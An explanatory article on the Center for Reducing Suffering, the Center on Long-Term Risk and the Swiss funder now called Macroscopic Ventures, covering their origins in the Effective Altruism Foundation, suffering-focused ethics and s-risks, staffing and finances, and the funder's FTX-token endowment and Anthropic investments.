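# The Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (later Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures)

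## How the Effective Altruism Foundation gave rise to several organisations

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a small research group that publishes books and essays on how to prevent severe suffering. Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, that makes grants and investments, many related to artificial intelligence. It was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) until July 2022, then Polaris Ventures until early 2025. Both organisations grew out of the circle around the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a German-Swiss charity concerned with preventing vast amounts of future suffering.

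EAF took its name from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. The charity has since closed, but its research continues at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, which has shared people and ideas with CRS and receives money from the Swiss funder.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Much of this work starts from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering. One of these views, negative utilitarianism, ranks outcomes only by how little suffering they contain, so happiness has no value of its own. A less sweeping view, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examined in his paper "The weight of suffering", is that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being could make up for it, even if happiness is good. Both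 views come up in the essays collected on *How Can We Best Reduce Suffering?*, the front page of the Center for Reducing Suffering's website.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. People in the field compare it with the better-known "x-risk", or existential risk, which is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Avoiding one does not mean avoiding the other. For example, a civilisation could last for millions of years and settle other planets, but create enormous numbers of suffering beings.

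The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* explains why the group focuses on the long-term future. The group holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, including wild animals, invertebrates and perhaps future artificial beings, and whenever it happens. It also estimates that the long-term future contains the vast majority of sentient beings "in expectation", meaning on average across possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. The argument therefore does not require a huge future to be certain. If all this is right, most of the suffering that anyone could prevent lies ahead, and the worst outcomes deserve particular attention because of their scale and severity, and because few people work on them.

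The argument is weakest on whether anyone alive now can predictably change what happens that far off. CRS concedes that things could go badly in many ways that are hard to foresee, that the long-run effects of any action are hard to foresee too, and that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more than they prevent. Its answer is to do more research and act cautiously, which is sensible but doesn't remove the doubt.

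In its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains its research focus by saying it believes s-risks would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society as a whole. Its earlier *Our plans for 2020* listed malevolence, accident and conflict as three routes to an s-risk. The researchers prioritised conflict and worried especially about threats. A powerful AI system, or a person with AI help, might threaten to do something its opponent finds abhorrent in order to win a concession, and might carry out the threat if bargaining broke down. They cited the Cold War as a case where threats had endangered civilisation.

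CRS is warier of settling on a single cause. It names both advanced AI and expansion into space as possible sources of worst-case outcomes, and it warns of the "most salient hypothesis bias". In the psychological study it refers to, people weighed two competing hypotheses and admitted that the less plausible one deserved some weight, but then ignored it when making predictions. CRS fears that people trying to reduce suffering will likewise focus on their favourite scenario and ignore the others.

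Donors also don't need to accept suffering-focused ethics to find this work worth funding. In their appeal to donors for 2020, Center on Long-Term Risk staff wrote that a donor might instead think that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures, or that the subject is neglected and reasonably tractable. They did ask donors to believe that the long-term future matters and that there is at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

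### From the Foundational Research Institute to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) consisted of a foundation in Basel, an association in Berlin and a corporation in the United States. On its website, EAF describes itself as a family of nonprofits that aimed at "doing the most good in terms of reducing suffering". Besides doing research, it ran Raising for Effective Giving, among other projects, according to *Effective Altruism Foundation*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion board.

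The research arm started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Volunteers did all the work in the first year and there were no expenses, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, and FRI spent $28,422 in 2014. In 2015 two predecessors of EAF, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out its activities. By 2020 the research group had a planned budget of $994,000, about 35 times its 2014 spending, and expected to employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff.

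Over the same years, EAF's purpose changed. It had chosen its name because it wanted to coordinate the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries, but it handed off that role in 2018. It also moved away from public advocacy for its ethical outlook. According to its plans for 2020, people concerned with s-risks and people concerned with existential risks had worked together little until 2018, though their philosophical views and interests overlapped. EAF's staff sought feedback from the latter group and, partly in response, decided to put more effort into research on s-risks and less into advocacy. They encouraged others who shared their concerns to do the same.

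In 2019 EAF worked on communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. Beckstead's guidelines recommended giving space to the beliefs and priorities of people who worry about s-risks. In its own guidelines, EAF asked writers with a pessimistic view of the future to consider stressing moral cooperation and uncertainty, partly to ensure that anyone persuaded by the writing would also share the group's commitment against violence. EAF hoped the guidelines would also raise interest among major funders, and it counted a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy as part of that interest. Some people in its network were unhappy with the outcome, and the staff listed their failure to consult more systematically among the year's mistakes.

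EAF's research group, which had been based in Basel and then Berlin, also moved its team of six to London in late 2019. It said the move would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and to collaborate with researchers in London and Oxford. The move also raised costs, because the group gave up free office space and faced a higher cost of living.

On 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that FRI had become CLR and that the organisation would stop using the EAF brand. Staff thought that "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described their work and was easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially now that both were in Britain. They found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for a group of their size. "Institute" is also a protected term in the United Kingdom, and it suggested a body that mainly published academic papers,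 while the group also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on careers.

The staff began with more than 600 ideas for a new name. They deliberately left "suffering" out of the one they chose because, in their experience, academics and other outsiders associated the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. They moved it to the tagline and the mission statement.

The legal entities kept the EAF name for the time being, and CLR remained a project of EAF. CLR became independent the next year. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, registered a new charity on 7 July 2021, and CLR moved its operations into it at the end of that year. The audited accounts date the transfer to "2021-22". The Charity Commission's page *Governance Center on Long-Term Risk* still lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" as a previous name of the charity.

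The Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) continued for three more years in a supporting role, receiving donations meant for CLR and paying out some grants on CLR's advice. In 2024 it decided to cease operations and transferred donations to CLR. It has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, which explains why CLR's website gives 2025 as the year EAF stopped operating.

### Who founded the other two organisations

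CLR is therefore EAF's direct successor. It took over EAF's research, operations and donations, and in its closing notice EAF directed supporters only to CLR. CRS and the Swiss funder are successors only in a looser sense. Both existed years before EAF closed and are connected to it through ideas and through people, some with closer ties to EAF than others.

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded CRS in 2020. Baumann was already writing about s-risks, and EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* lists his introductory FAQ from September 2017, a typology of s-risks from December 2018 and a piece on risk factors from February 2019. EAF's staff included the piece on risk factors in their review of 2019 publications but marked Baumann as an "independent researcher", and they thanked him for comments on their plans. His biography in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* mentions a job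 as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and research at University College London, but no post at EAF. He therefore appears to have been a regular collaborator before 2020, with no documented formal position.

After co-founding CRS, he took on formal roles at CLR, the organisation that continues EAF's work. He has been a trustee of CLR since 1 December 2021 and is one of three managers of its grant fund. CLR names him on the fund's page among the people responsible for a grant as recent as March 2026.

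There is much less evidence connecting Vinding to this circle. *About*, the author page on his website, lists a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen, his books and his co-founding of CRS, which he left in 2026 to do independent research. Neither that page nor his CRS biography mentions any role at EAF or CLR. He has no documented formal tie to the circle and is connected to it through the subject he works on and through Baumann.

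CRS took up work close to the moral advocacy that EAF's staff had cut back. One of its two stated aims is to develop ethical views that give priority to suffering. Its founders describe it more broadly, as a research programme on how best to reduce suffering. The timing suggests a division of labour in which CRS made the ethical case while CLR concentrated on AI conflict, but this is an inference.

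Ruairí Donnelly was president of the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), as the Swiss funder was first called, when its *Transparency* (2021) listed the board. He became important later in connection with tokens issued by the crypto exchange FTX. EAF's staff thanked him and Baumann for feedback on their plans for 2020. The acknowledgement gives him no title and the board list mentions no earlier post, so they show only that he knew of EAF's plans.

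Donnelly's three colleagues on that 2021 board make the connection far clearer, because all of them came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Jonas Vollmer had run CLR until June 2020, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. Daniel Kestenholz had been a part-time operations analyst there and also left in 2020. David Althaus, the vice president, was with CLR when he and Baumann wrote a joint post in April 2020. The overlap has lasted. Althaus is now president of EAF's Swiss foundation, which is in liquidation, Kestenholz is its liquidator, and Vollmer is a trustee of CLR alongside Baumann.

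"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", the joint post by Althaus and Baumann, is the best example of ideas passing between the groups. It considered what might happen if people with strong psychopathic, sadistic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits gained great power. When Baumann introduced himself and the newly founded CRS to the EA Forum in September 2020, he called it his most upvoted post there. CLR took up malevolence as its second focus area for 2021. In April 2026 the EA Forum's page on Macroscopic Ventures still listed the post as further reading on the funder, whose main concerns by then included AI misuse by malevolent or fanatical people.

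### Foundings and name changes

The evidence favours 2019 as the year CERR was founded, though early sources disagree. In a December 2020 document, CLR's staff called CERR "newly founded", but also wrote that some of them had begun advising it "last year", meaning 2019. The EA Forum entry on the funder first gave 2020, before an editor changed it to 2019, and Macroscopic Ventures gives 2019 in its own profile on a nonprofit jobs site. CERR had not yet publicly announced its work in December 2020, so it may well have looked newer than it was.

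- **July 2013:** The Foundational Research Institute starts as a volunteer project.
- **2019:** CERR begins in Basel.
- **March 2020:** The Foundational Research Institute becomes the Center on Long-Term Risk and drops the EAF brand.
- **2020:** Baumann and Vinding found the Center for Reducing Suffering.
- **July 2021:** CLR's new charity joins the register in England and Wales. Operations move to it from EAF at the end of the year.
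- **July 2022:** CERR becomes Polaris Ventures.
- **December 2024:** EAF's Swiss foundation enters liquidation.
- **Early 2025:** Polaris Ventures becomes Macroscopic Ventures.

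## The Center for Reducing Suffering: its arguments, output and finances

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) publishes its main arguments in free books. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues that reducing suffering should come first, and his *Reasoned Politics* (2022) applies that view to policy. Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is about s-risks.

### Why extreme suffering should come first

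Vinding starts from what extreme suffering is like for the sufferer. A torture victim may find the pain unbearable and want only for it to stop. Nothing comparable happens when a possible happy life never begins, because nobody exists to miss it. Vinding concludes that preventing extreme suffering deserves priority over creating happiness, and that it is wrong to create happiness for some when this means torment for others. In its summary of the book, the Center for Reducing Suffering also mentions a "moral realist" case, an argument that minimising extreme suffering is right regardless of what anyone values.

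Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who has worked part-time for CRS, illustrates the asymmetry with an example. It seems right to rush an injured stranger to hospital to spare them chronic pain, even if this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to drive the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) calls the extra pleasure a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad, and argues that imposing a risk of great harm for such a benefit is especially objectionable.

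The example supports giving suffering some priority, but not the strongest versions of the view. Someone can agree about the driver and still think that a great deal of happiness outweighs a little suffering. The intuition may also arise partly because the pedestrians never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it.

The best-known objection is that these views seem to favour a world with no one in it. If only suffering counts, an empty world is perfect, and it would be good if everyone died painlessly tonight. Most people find that absurd. The objection also applies to the less sweeping view that no amount of happiness can make up for the very worst suffering. If outcomes are all that matter, that view still ranks an empty world above any world that contains such suffering.

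Defenders can reply that a person can prioritise suffering and still hold that killing is wrong. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has a similar problem, since it would favour killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. Teo Ajantaival, a former CRS researcher, defends "minimalist" views, on which things are good only insofar as they reduce something bad. He argues that on these views a life can still be very valuable because of what it does for others.

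Vinding also has a practical reply. In a 2021 essay, he and Baumann argued that humanity's effect on s-risks is "double-tailed" when s-risks from alien civilisations are included. Humans might cause astronomical suffering, but they might also prevent it elsewhere, so their disappearance could make things worse. CRS also thinks that escalating conflict could plausibly lead to the worst futures, which is a reason not to threaten what nearly everyone else values. In March 2025, Ajantaival argued in a CRS essay that people with quite different ethical views can agree on "non-extinctionist" ways of reducing s-risks.

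The practical reply gives people who hold these views good reasons not to try to bring about an empty world, but a negative utilitarian still has to accept that a painlessly empty world would be better than this one. A reader who finds that absurd has a reason to reject negative utilitarianism, though not every view that gives suffering priority.

### How an s-risk could arise

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their cause. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a by-product of something people want, agential if someone causes it on purpose, and natural if it happens without a powerful agent's involvement.

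Factory farming shows how incidental suffering comes about. Most farmers and shoppers don't want to hurt animals. They want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it involves miserable conditions. Some would prefer a way without suffering but won't pay for it. Baumann notes that factory farming is not a realized s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Suffering on that scale could occur if the same economics took hold on many planets, or if companies found it profitable to run huge numbers of artificial minds that could suffer. Baumann also worries that scientists might simulate such minds to gain information, and that other people might do so for entertainment.

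If someone kept animals in misery for pleasure, the suffering would be agential. Besides sadism, Baumann lists hatred between groups, the desire for vengeance, and threats in an escalating war as causes of agential suffering. The suffering of wild animals from hunger, disease and predators is natural. But if people spread wildlife to other planets while making those planets habitable, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental, though the animals might suffer in the same way. He worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering.

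In his 2023 *Review of the book*, Mat Rozas praises *Avoiding the Worst* but finds the threshold in Baumann's definition of an s-risk too restrictive. He would count any scenario with "substantial amounts of suffering", which might include factory farming. He also imagines a universe full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort. The total discomfort would be astronomical, so Rozas thinks Baumann would have to call this future a serious s-risk. This objection seems to fail, because the definition that Knutsson quotes from the book requires *severe* suffering. Rozas is more convincing when he says that it is hard to tell exactly where an s-risk begins.

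### Risk factors and broad measures

Baumann looks for risk factors instead of trying to predict which of these scenarios will happen. A risk factor makes an s-risk more likely or more severe, as smoking does with heart disease. The factors he and others have proposed include some forms of advanced technology, large-scale settlement of space, conflict, malevolent actors and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. Knutsson thinks the ability to create vast numbers of new beings may be a more basic factor than the others, because misery is limited as long as the number of beings is fixed.

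This reasoning leads Baumann to prefer measures that would help in many scenarios to those aimed at a single one. Medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and Baumann suspects that all his examples together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, his 2021 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, he argued that the values of future decision-makers are probably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. He therefore favours moral advocacy, above all persuading people to care about all sentient beings. According to Rozas, he also wants better political institutions, such as parliamentary rather than presidential systems. He considers it unrealistic to halt technological progress, so he supports work on AI safety.

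The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sees more merit in narrow measures. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that broad measures could have many unintended effects and backfire, while targeted ones, such as designing AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, might avoid this. Baumann partly agrees. He thinks that widening people's moral concern could stir up conflict or entrench the wrong values, though Rozas considers that much less plausible than a good result.

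Whether to favor broad measures depends largely on how much one thinks one knows about the future of AI. In its *Strategic Plan*, the Center for Reducing Suffering remains "agnostic" about how best to influence transformative AI, because it is unsure whether, when and in what form powerful systems will emerge. Broad measures make sense given that much uncertainty. They are a weaker choice for anyone who thinks a few AI developers will settle most of what matters within years, since changing a society's values usually takes much longer.

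*Reasoned Politics* applies the broad approach to government. Vinding proposes that people first reflect on their values and then look at the evidence about which policies serve those values. Two people arguing about a tax on meat, for example, would first ask how much the suffering of farmed animals matters, and only then whether the tax would reduce it. Vinding draws on political psychology for ways to make political discussion more honest and cooperative. He also works out which policies seem most likely to reduce severe suffering if all sentient beings count. Separating the two steps helps show what a disagreement is about, but it doesn't settle disagreements over values, and a reader who rejects Vinding's values may reject his policies too.

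### Malevolent actors

In their post *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Baumann (2020) examine one of these risk factors in detail. They describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad". Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. The traits overlap, and mild forms are common, so Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of them. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin.

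Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often seek power and are more willing to take reckless risks and make threats. Advanced technology would make them more dangerous, because a dictator who controlled powerful AI might never lose power, and might never die if it became possible to copy a mind onto a computer. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that they can prove little of this, and they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak".

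Their main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Much of what psychologists know comes from studying people with a diagnosis or a criminal record, but the most dangerous people may have enough self-control to avoid both. Former colleagues could give evidence, though a manipulative person might have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain. Althaus and Baumann imagine using such tests like security clearances to screen heads of government, chief executives and perhaps the people whose judgements guide the training of powerful AI.

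They also suggest political measures, such as promoting democracy, reducing polarisation and electing more women, since the traits are more common in men. Their most contentious idea is that if parents come to choose among embryos, they could avoid those with an extreme genetic tendency towards the dark traits, say above the 99th percentile. They estimate that genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality. Althaus and Baumann say they don't advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they consider public advocacy of this kind of selection premature.

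One objection is that ideology and political instability explain atrocities better than personality does, and that power corrupts people who were not malevolent to begin with. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history. They reply that tens of millions of people already work against those ideologies or for political stability, and that individuals still matter. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This is weak evidence at best, because the Soviet Union had also changed by the time they led it. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

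Critics could also worry about misuse and mistakes. A government might label its opponents psychopaths, or select against "antisocial" traits to breed obedience. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both dangers and call for caution and more research, but that offers little protection. Errors would be a serious problem even with honest testers. If 10 out of 1,000 candidates were malevolent, and a test caught 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would flag 9 malevolent people and 99 innocent ones. A test for high office would therefore need to be extremely accurate, or be used only to decide whom to investigate further.

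The political measures do not depend on such a test, though Althaus and Baumann admit that many people already work on them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from malevolent actors*, rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas. Althaus and Baumann's essay is probably CRS's best example of an idea that others took up, and the Swiss funder later made grants in the area. But CRS claims only part of the credit, since CLR paid for Althaus's work on the essay.

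### Are s-risks too unlikely or too hard to influence?

Baumann's case for working on s-risks uses expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk occurring at no less than one in a thousand. He argues that the possible suffering is so vast that even this probability makes prevention a top priority. 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but says this is hard to know because so few people study them. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them.

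Arguments of this form can justify implausible conclusions. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. If only expected value counts, a big enough reward makes it rational to hand over the wallet, however unlikely the promise is. One way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* objects that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems somewhat arbitrary. Baumann's probability of one in a thousand is far above both, so his argument doesn't rely on extremely small probabilities.

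Baumann's answer to the charge that s-risks are too unlikely therefore holds if his estimate is roughly right. Nobody can check the estimate against past cases, because no s-risk has ever come true. Factory farming shows that an industry can cause enormous suffering that few people want, but not how likely something similar is on a scale many times larger.

It is harder to show that anyone can do something about s-risks now. Many other people will shape the far future, and their actions could undo whatever today's researchers achieve. Baumann replies that early efforts in such a neglected field are very likely to be effective. In a 2017 FAQ on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website, he also argued that if people can do useful work on AI safety now, they can do useful work on s-risks too. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's point that starting early gives people more time to change course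 and improve their abilities.

This answer is weaker. Neglect means that any easy opportunities may remain, but it doesn't show that there were any. It is also uncertain whether a project would lower the risk or raise it. Cutting a one-in-a-thousand risk by 1 per cent removes a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, which could do a great deal of good, but a project that backfired by the same amount would do just as much harm. Baumann's estimate of the risk doesn't show which outcome to expect. His argument supports research, and efforts to prepare people who might act later, better than it supports confident intervention today. CRS's strategy mostly fits that conclusion, since CRS describes its goal as building capacity over long timescales.

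### Staff, money and recent work

CRS was very small at first. In 2021 it added two staff members, Ajantaival for research and Winston Oswald-Drummond for operations and outreach, and paid four interns, according to its *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022). Its *Year in Review 2023* (2023) lists a team of Vinding, Baumann, Ajantaival, Knutsson and Alistair Webster, who handled communications. Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft data scientist who has written over 100 pieces on ethics and suffering, was an advisor.

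By late 2025 the staff had shrunk to Vinding, Baumann and Webster, and then four people joined: Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, David Veldran and Zoe Roy-Stang. One of the co-founders explained in a comment under the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) fundraising post that the seven did the work of about five full-time employees. The co-founder took no regular salary, and the others received moderate pay. Vinding left in 2026.

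| Period | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £77,803 | £81,477 |
| 2023, to October | £94,870 | £75,555 |
| 2024, January to October | £102,550 | £89,939 |

CRS spends nearly all its money on staff, about 96 per cent in 2021 and 99 per cent in the first ten months of 2024. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *2024 Financial Report* (2024) contains errors. Its opening balance is identical to the one for 2023, and subtracting the year's spending from the stated total of £172,455 leaves about £82,500, not the reported £57,646. CRS had said it would update the figures, so this may be a copying mistake in a provisional report, but the size of the reserves at that point is unclear.

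In late 2025, CRS put its usual yearly budget at around $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. It had $75,000 in reserve, enough for four and a half months at the 2026 rate, down from about nine months two years earlier (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023). It was taking on staff and asked donors for at least $150,000.

CRS doesn't name its donors. It stated in its 2021 and 2024 reports that all its funding came from individuals, and on its transparency page it mentions only "a diverse group of individuals". That would exclude the Swiss funder, and there is no record of a grant from it to CRS. It wouldn't exclude personal gifts from people connected with the funder.

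In recent years CRS has put more effort into outreach. In 2024 it ran its first fellowship, an introduction to s-risks, and gave out thousands of books, including 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* at one conference in London, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering (2024). Ajantaival also published his essays as a book, *Minimalist Axiologies*. In 2025 he published his essay on common ground, and Knutsson published his journal article. Late that year CRS launched a Substack newsletter. The first piece, by Veldran, was about how to present suffering-focused ethics.

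Some larger projects have taken longer than planned. CRS first announced an introductory video course on s-risks for early 2024, then for early 2025. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, a book about ethics and self-help for people who want to reduce suffering, was also due in 2024. He had finished 10 of its 16 chapters by the end of that year and a complete first draft by late 2025. At that point, CRS planned to publish it in early 2026.

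## Where the Swiss funder's money came from

Most of the Swiss funder's money came from Ruairí Donnelly, a co-founder of the charity and an early employee of FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried launched FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019, and it went bankrupt in November 2022. Donnelly gave up $562,000 of salary for FTT, the exchange's own digital token, and asked FTX to send the tokens to the charity. Their value later rose enormously. The charity sold some of them and invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

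### How a salary became an endowment

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched. The Wall Street Journal reported on his donation in February 2023. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of that article, *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, FTX offered early employees FTT at 5 cents a token, weeks before the public could buy it. Donnelly asked for $562,000 of his salary in tokens at that price, and FTX sent them to the charity as a grant.

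At the 5 cents each that Donnelly paid, $562,000 buys 11.24 million tokens. Public trading opened at $1, so the gift was then worth about $11.2 million on paper. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. He left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the charity, according to CryptoPotato, a news site that also summarised the Journal's article.

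Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that his client had intended to give part of his income to charity since joining Alameda in 2017. He said a colleague of Donnelly's had donated FTT worth $30,000. If those tokens were also valued at 5 cents each, the colleague gave another 600,000.

The donation cost Donnelly $562,000 in pay. The other $10.7 million or so of its value at the opening price came from the staff discount. Start-ups often let early employees buy in cheaply because the venture may fail, and FTT could have failed too. But someone who didn't work at FTX could not have made the same gift for $562,000.

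Donnelly also helped run a charity that sold FTT to the public while he held a senior post at the company that issued it. He may have known things about FTX that the buyers didn't. The summaries of the Journal's article contain no allegation that he used such knowledge. According to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from Halperin's law firm, nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct.

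### The rise and fall of the charity's assets

The charity's reported wealth grew about twelvefold in less than a year, then fell by almost three-quarters by February 2023.

| Date | Reported wealth |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million |
| May 2021 | about $350 million, mostly illiquid |
| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid |
| July 2022 | about $200 million |
| February 2023 | about $150 million, of which about $30 million was stuck on FTX |

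The first four figures come from successive versions of the EA Forum entry on the funder. The entry takes the 2020 figure from a document by Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and it also cites the funder's transparency page. The 2021 figures are for equity, which is what the charity owned minus what it owed. "Illiquid" assets are hard to sell quickly at full price, so the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), as the funder was then called, did not have $550 million ready to spend in September 2021.

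FTT is the most likely explanation for the growth. The $45 million of late 2020 is about $4 for each token Donnelly donated. By May 2021, CERR's equity had risen by about another $305 million. Anthropic can't account for that, because its first funding round raised only $124 million in total. CryptoPotato's summary of the Journal's article also attributes most of the charity's wealth to Donnelly's tokens.

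The fall that followed also fits this explanation, because cryptocurrency prices crashed in the first half of 2022. CERR's reported wealth dropped by $350 million, and grants were much too small to cause this, since its two large commitments of 2021 came to $18 million. But the EA Forum entry doesn't break the totals down, so the exact contribution of FTT is unknown.

Some retellings of the Journal's article get the last figure in the table wrong. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* first describes the $150 million as the charity's proceeds from selling the donated tokens at $1. That can't be right, because 11.2 million tokens at $1 each would bring in about $11 million. Raising $150 million would have required an average price above $13. Coinlive, which also summarised the article, and CryptoPotato both give $150 million as the charity's total assets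 and $30 million as the part stranded on FTX, as does CryptoSlate further down the page.

### The frozen account and the FTX bankruptcy

When FTX went bankrupt, its customers lost access to their accounts, including Polaris Ventures (the funder's name since July), which had about a fifth of its assets there. Donnelly tried to sell the rights to the account for "cents on the dollar", according to CryptoPotato. The buyer in such a sale pays a fraction of the balance upfront and later collects whatever the bankruptcy court pays out. It is unclear whether he found a buyer, or how much of the $30 million Polaris eventually recovered.

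CryptoSlate adds that Polaris filed a motion to unlock the money, and that Halperin defended his client in a court filing. The other summaries don't mention a motion, and Mintz says Halperin was speaking to the Journal. CryptoSlate may have mistaken an interview for a filing.

Polaris also faced the risk that FTX would demand the original gift back. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed, to pay its creditors. In December 2022 the FTX companies announced that they would seek the return of donations to charities and political campaigns, and would sue any recipient that refused, CryptoSlate reported. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, later settled with them and repaid about $26.8 million. This was everything its British and American branches had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to ChainCatcher's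 *A charity has agreed to repay approximately $26.8 million in donations*.

Press reports mention no similar claim against the Swiss funder, but one could appear in court records or have been settled privately.

Such a claim would have depended largely on whether the gift came from FTX or from Donnelly. The charity's financial statements list the tokens as a grant from FTX. Halperin replied that they were his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". Both descriptions can be accurate, because an employer can send part of someone's pay to a charity at that person's request. Halperin's argument is strong, because in return for the tokens FTX no longer had to pay Donnelly $562,000. FTX's creditors could answer that tokens about to trade at $1 were worth far more than 5 cents, so the company had given most of their value away. But Donnelly made his gift around the time FTX launched, more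 than three years before the bankruptcy, whereas Effective Ventures repaid money from the year of the collapse.

A reader can accept Halperin's account and still feel uneasy about the money, because members of the public paid for the tokens the charity sold. Anyone who still held FTT in November 2022 lost most of its value, though buyers who sold in 2021 may have made a large profit. The sales clearly benefited the charity, but it is much harder to say whether they left its buyers worse off.

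### The investments in Anthropic

CERR invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. The Series A raised $124 million in 2021, according to the EA Forum entry on Anthropic. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Bankman-Fried led the Series B, which raised $580 million. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of his senior colleagues at Alameda and FTX, also took part. CERR, a charity that owed most of its wealth to FTX's token, was thus investing alongside FTX's leaders, though Donnelly had left FTX by then.

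The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists CERR's 2021 investment in Anthropic among the investments and grants that CERR made "based in part on our recommendations". The center's staff were satisfied with the size and rigour of their recommendations that year, but admitted that they had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through people they already knew, and had made no progress on comparing causes systematically.

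CLR was not an independent adviser either. Donnelly chaired its board in 2021 while he was president of CERR, and CLR's staff warned that they might struggle to keep operating at the same level without CERR's money. The staff therefore had some reason to recommend what CERR's leaders already favoured, although nothing in the review suggests that they did.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic (2026) said in its closing announcement that the offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That comes to about $93.5 billion, more than 130 times what the Series A and Series B raised together. Anyone who invested in 2021 and kept the shares has probably made an enormous profit.

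The Swiss funder's share of that profit is unknown. The totals for the two rounds don't show how much CERR invested, and each later round reduced earlier investors' percentage of the company. American rules generally require a company going public to list shareholders with more than 5 per cent of its voting shares, along with anyone selling in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, would not have to list a smaller investor that kept its shares. The funder may also have sold its shares. The EA Forum entry on Macroscopic Ventures, the funder's current name, calls the two rounds "past investments", which could mean that it no longer owns the shares or only that it bought them years ago.

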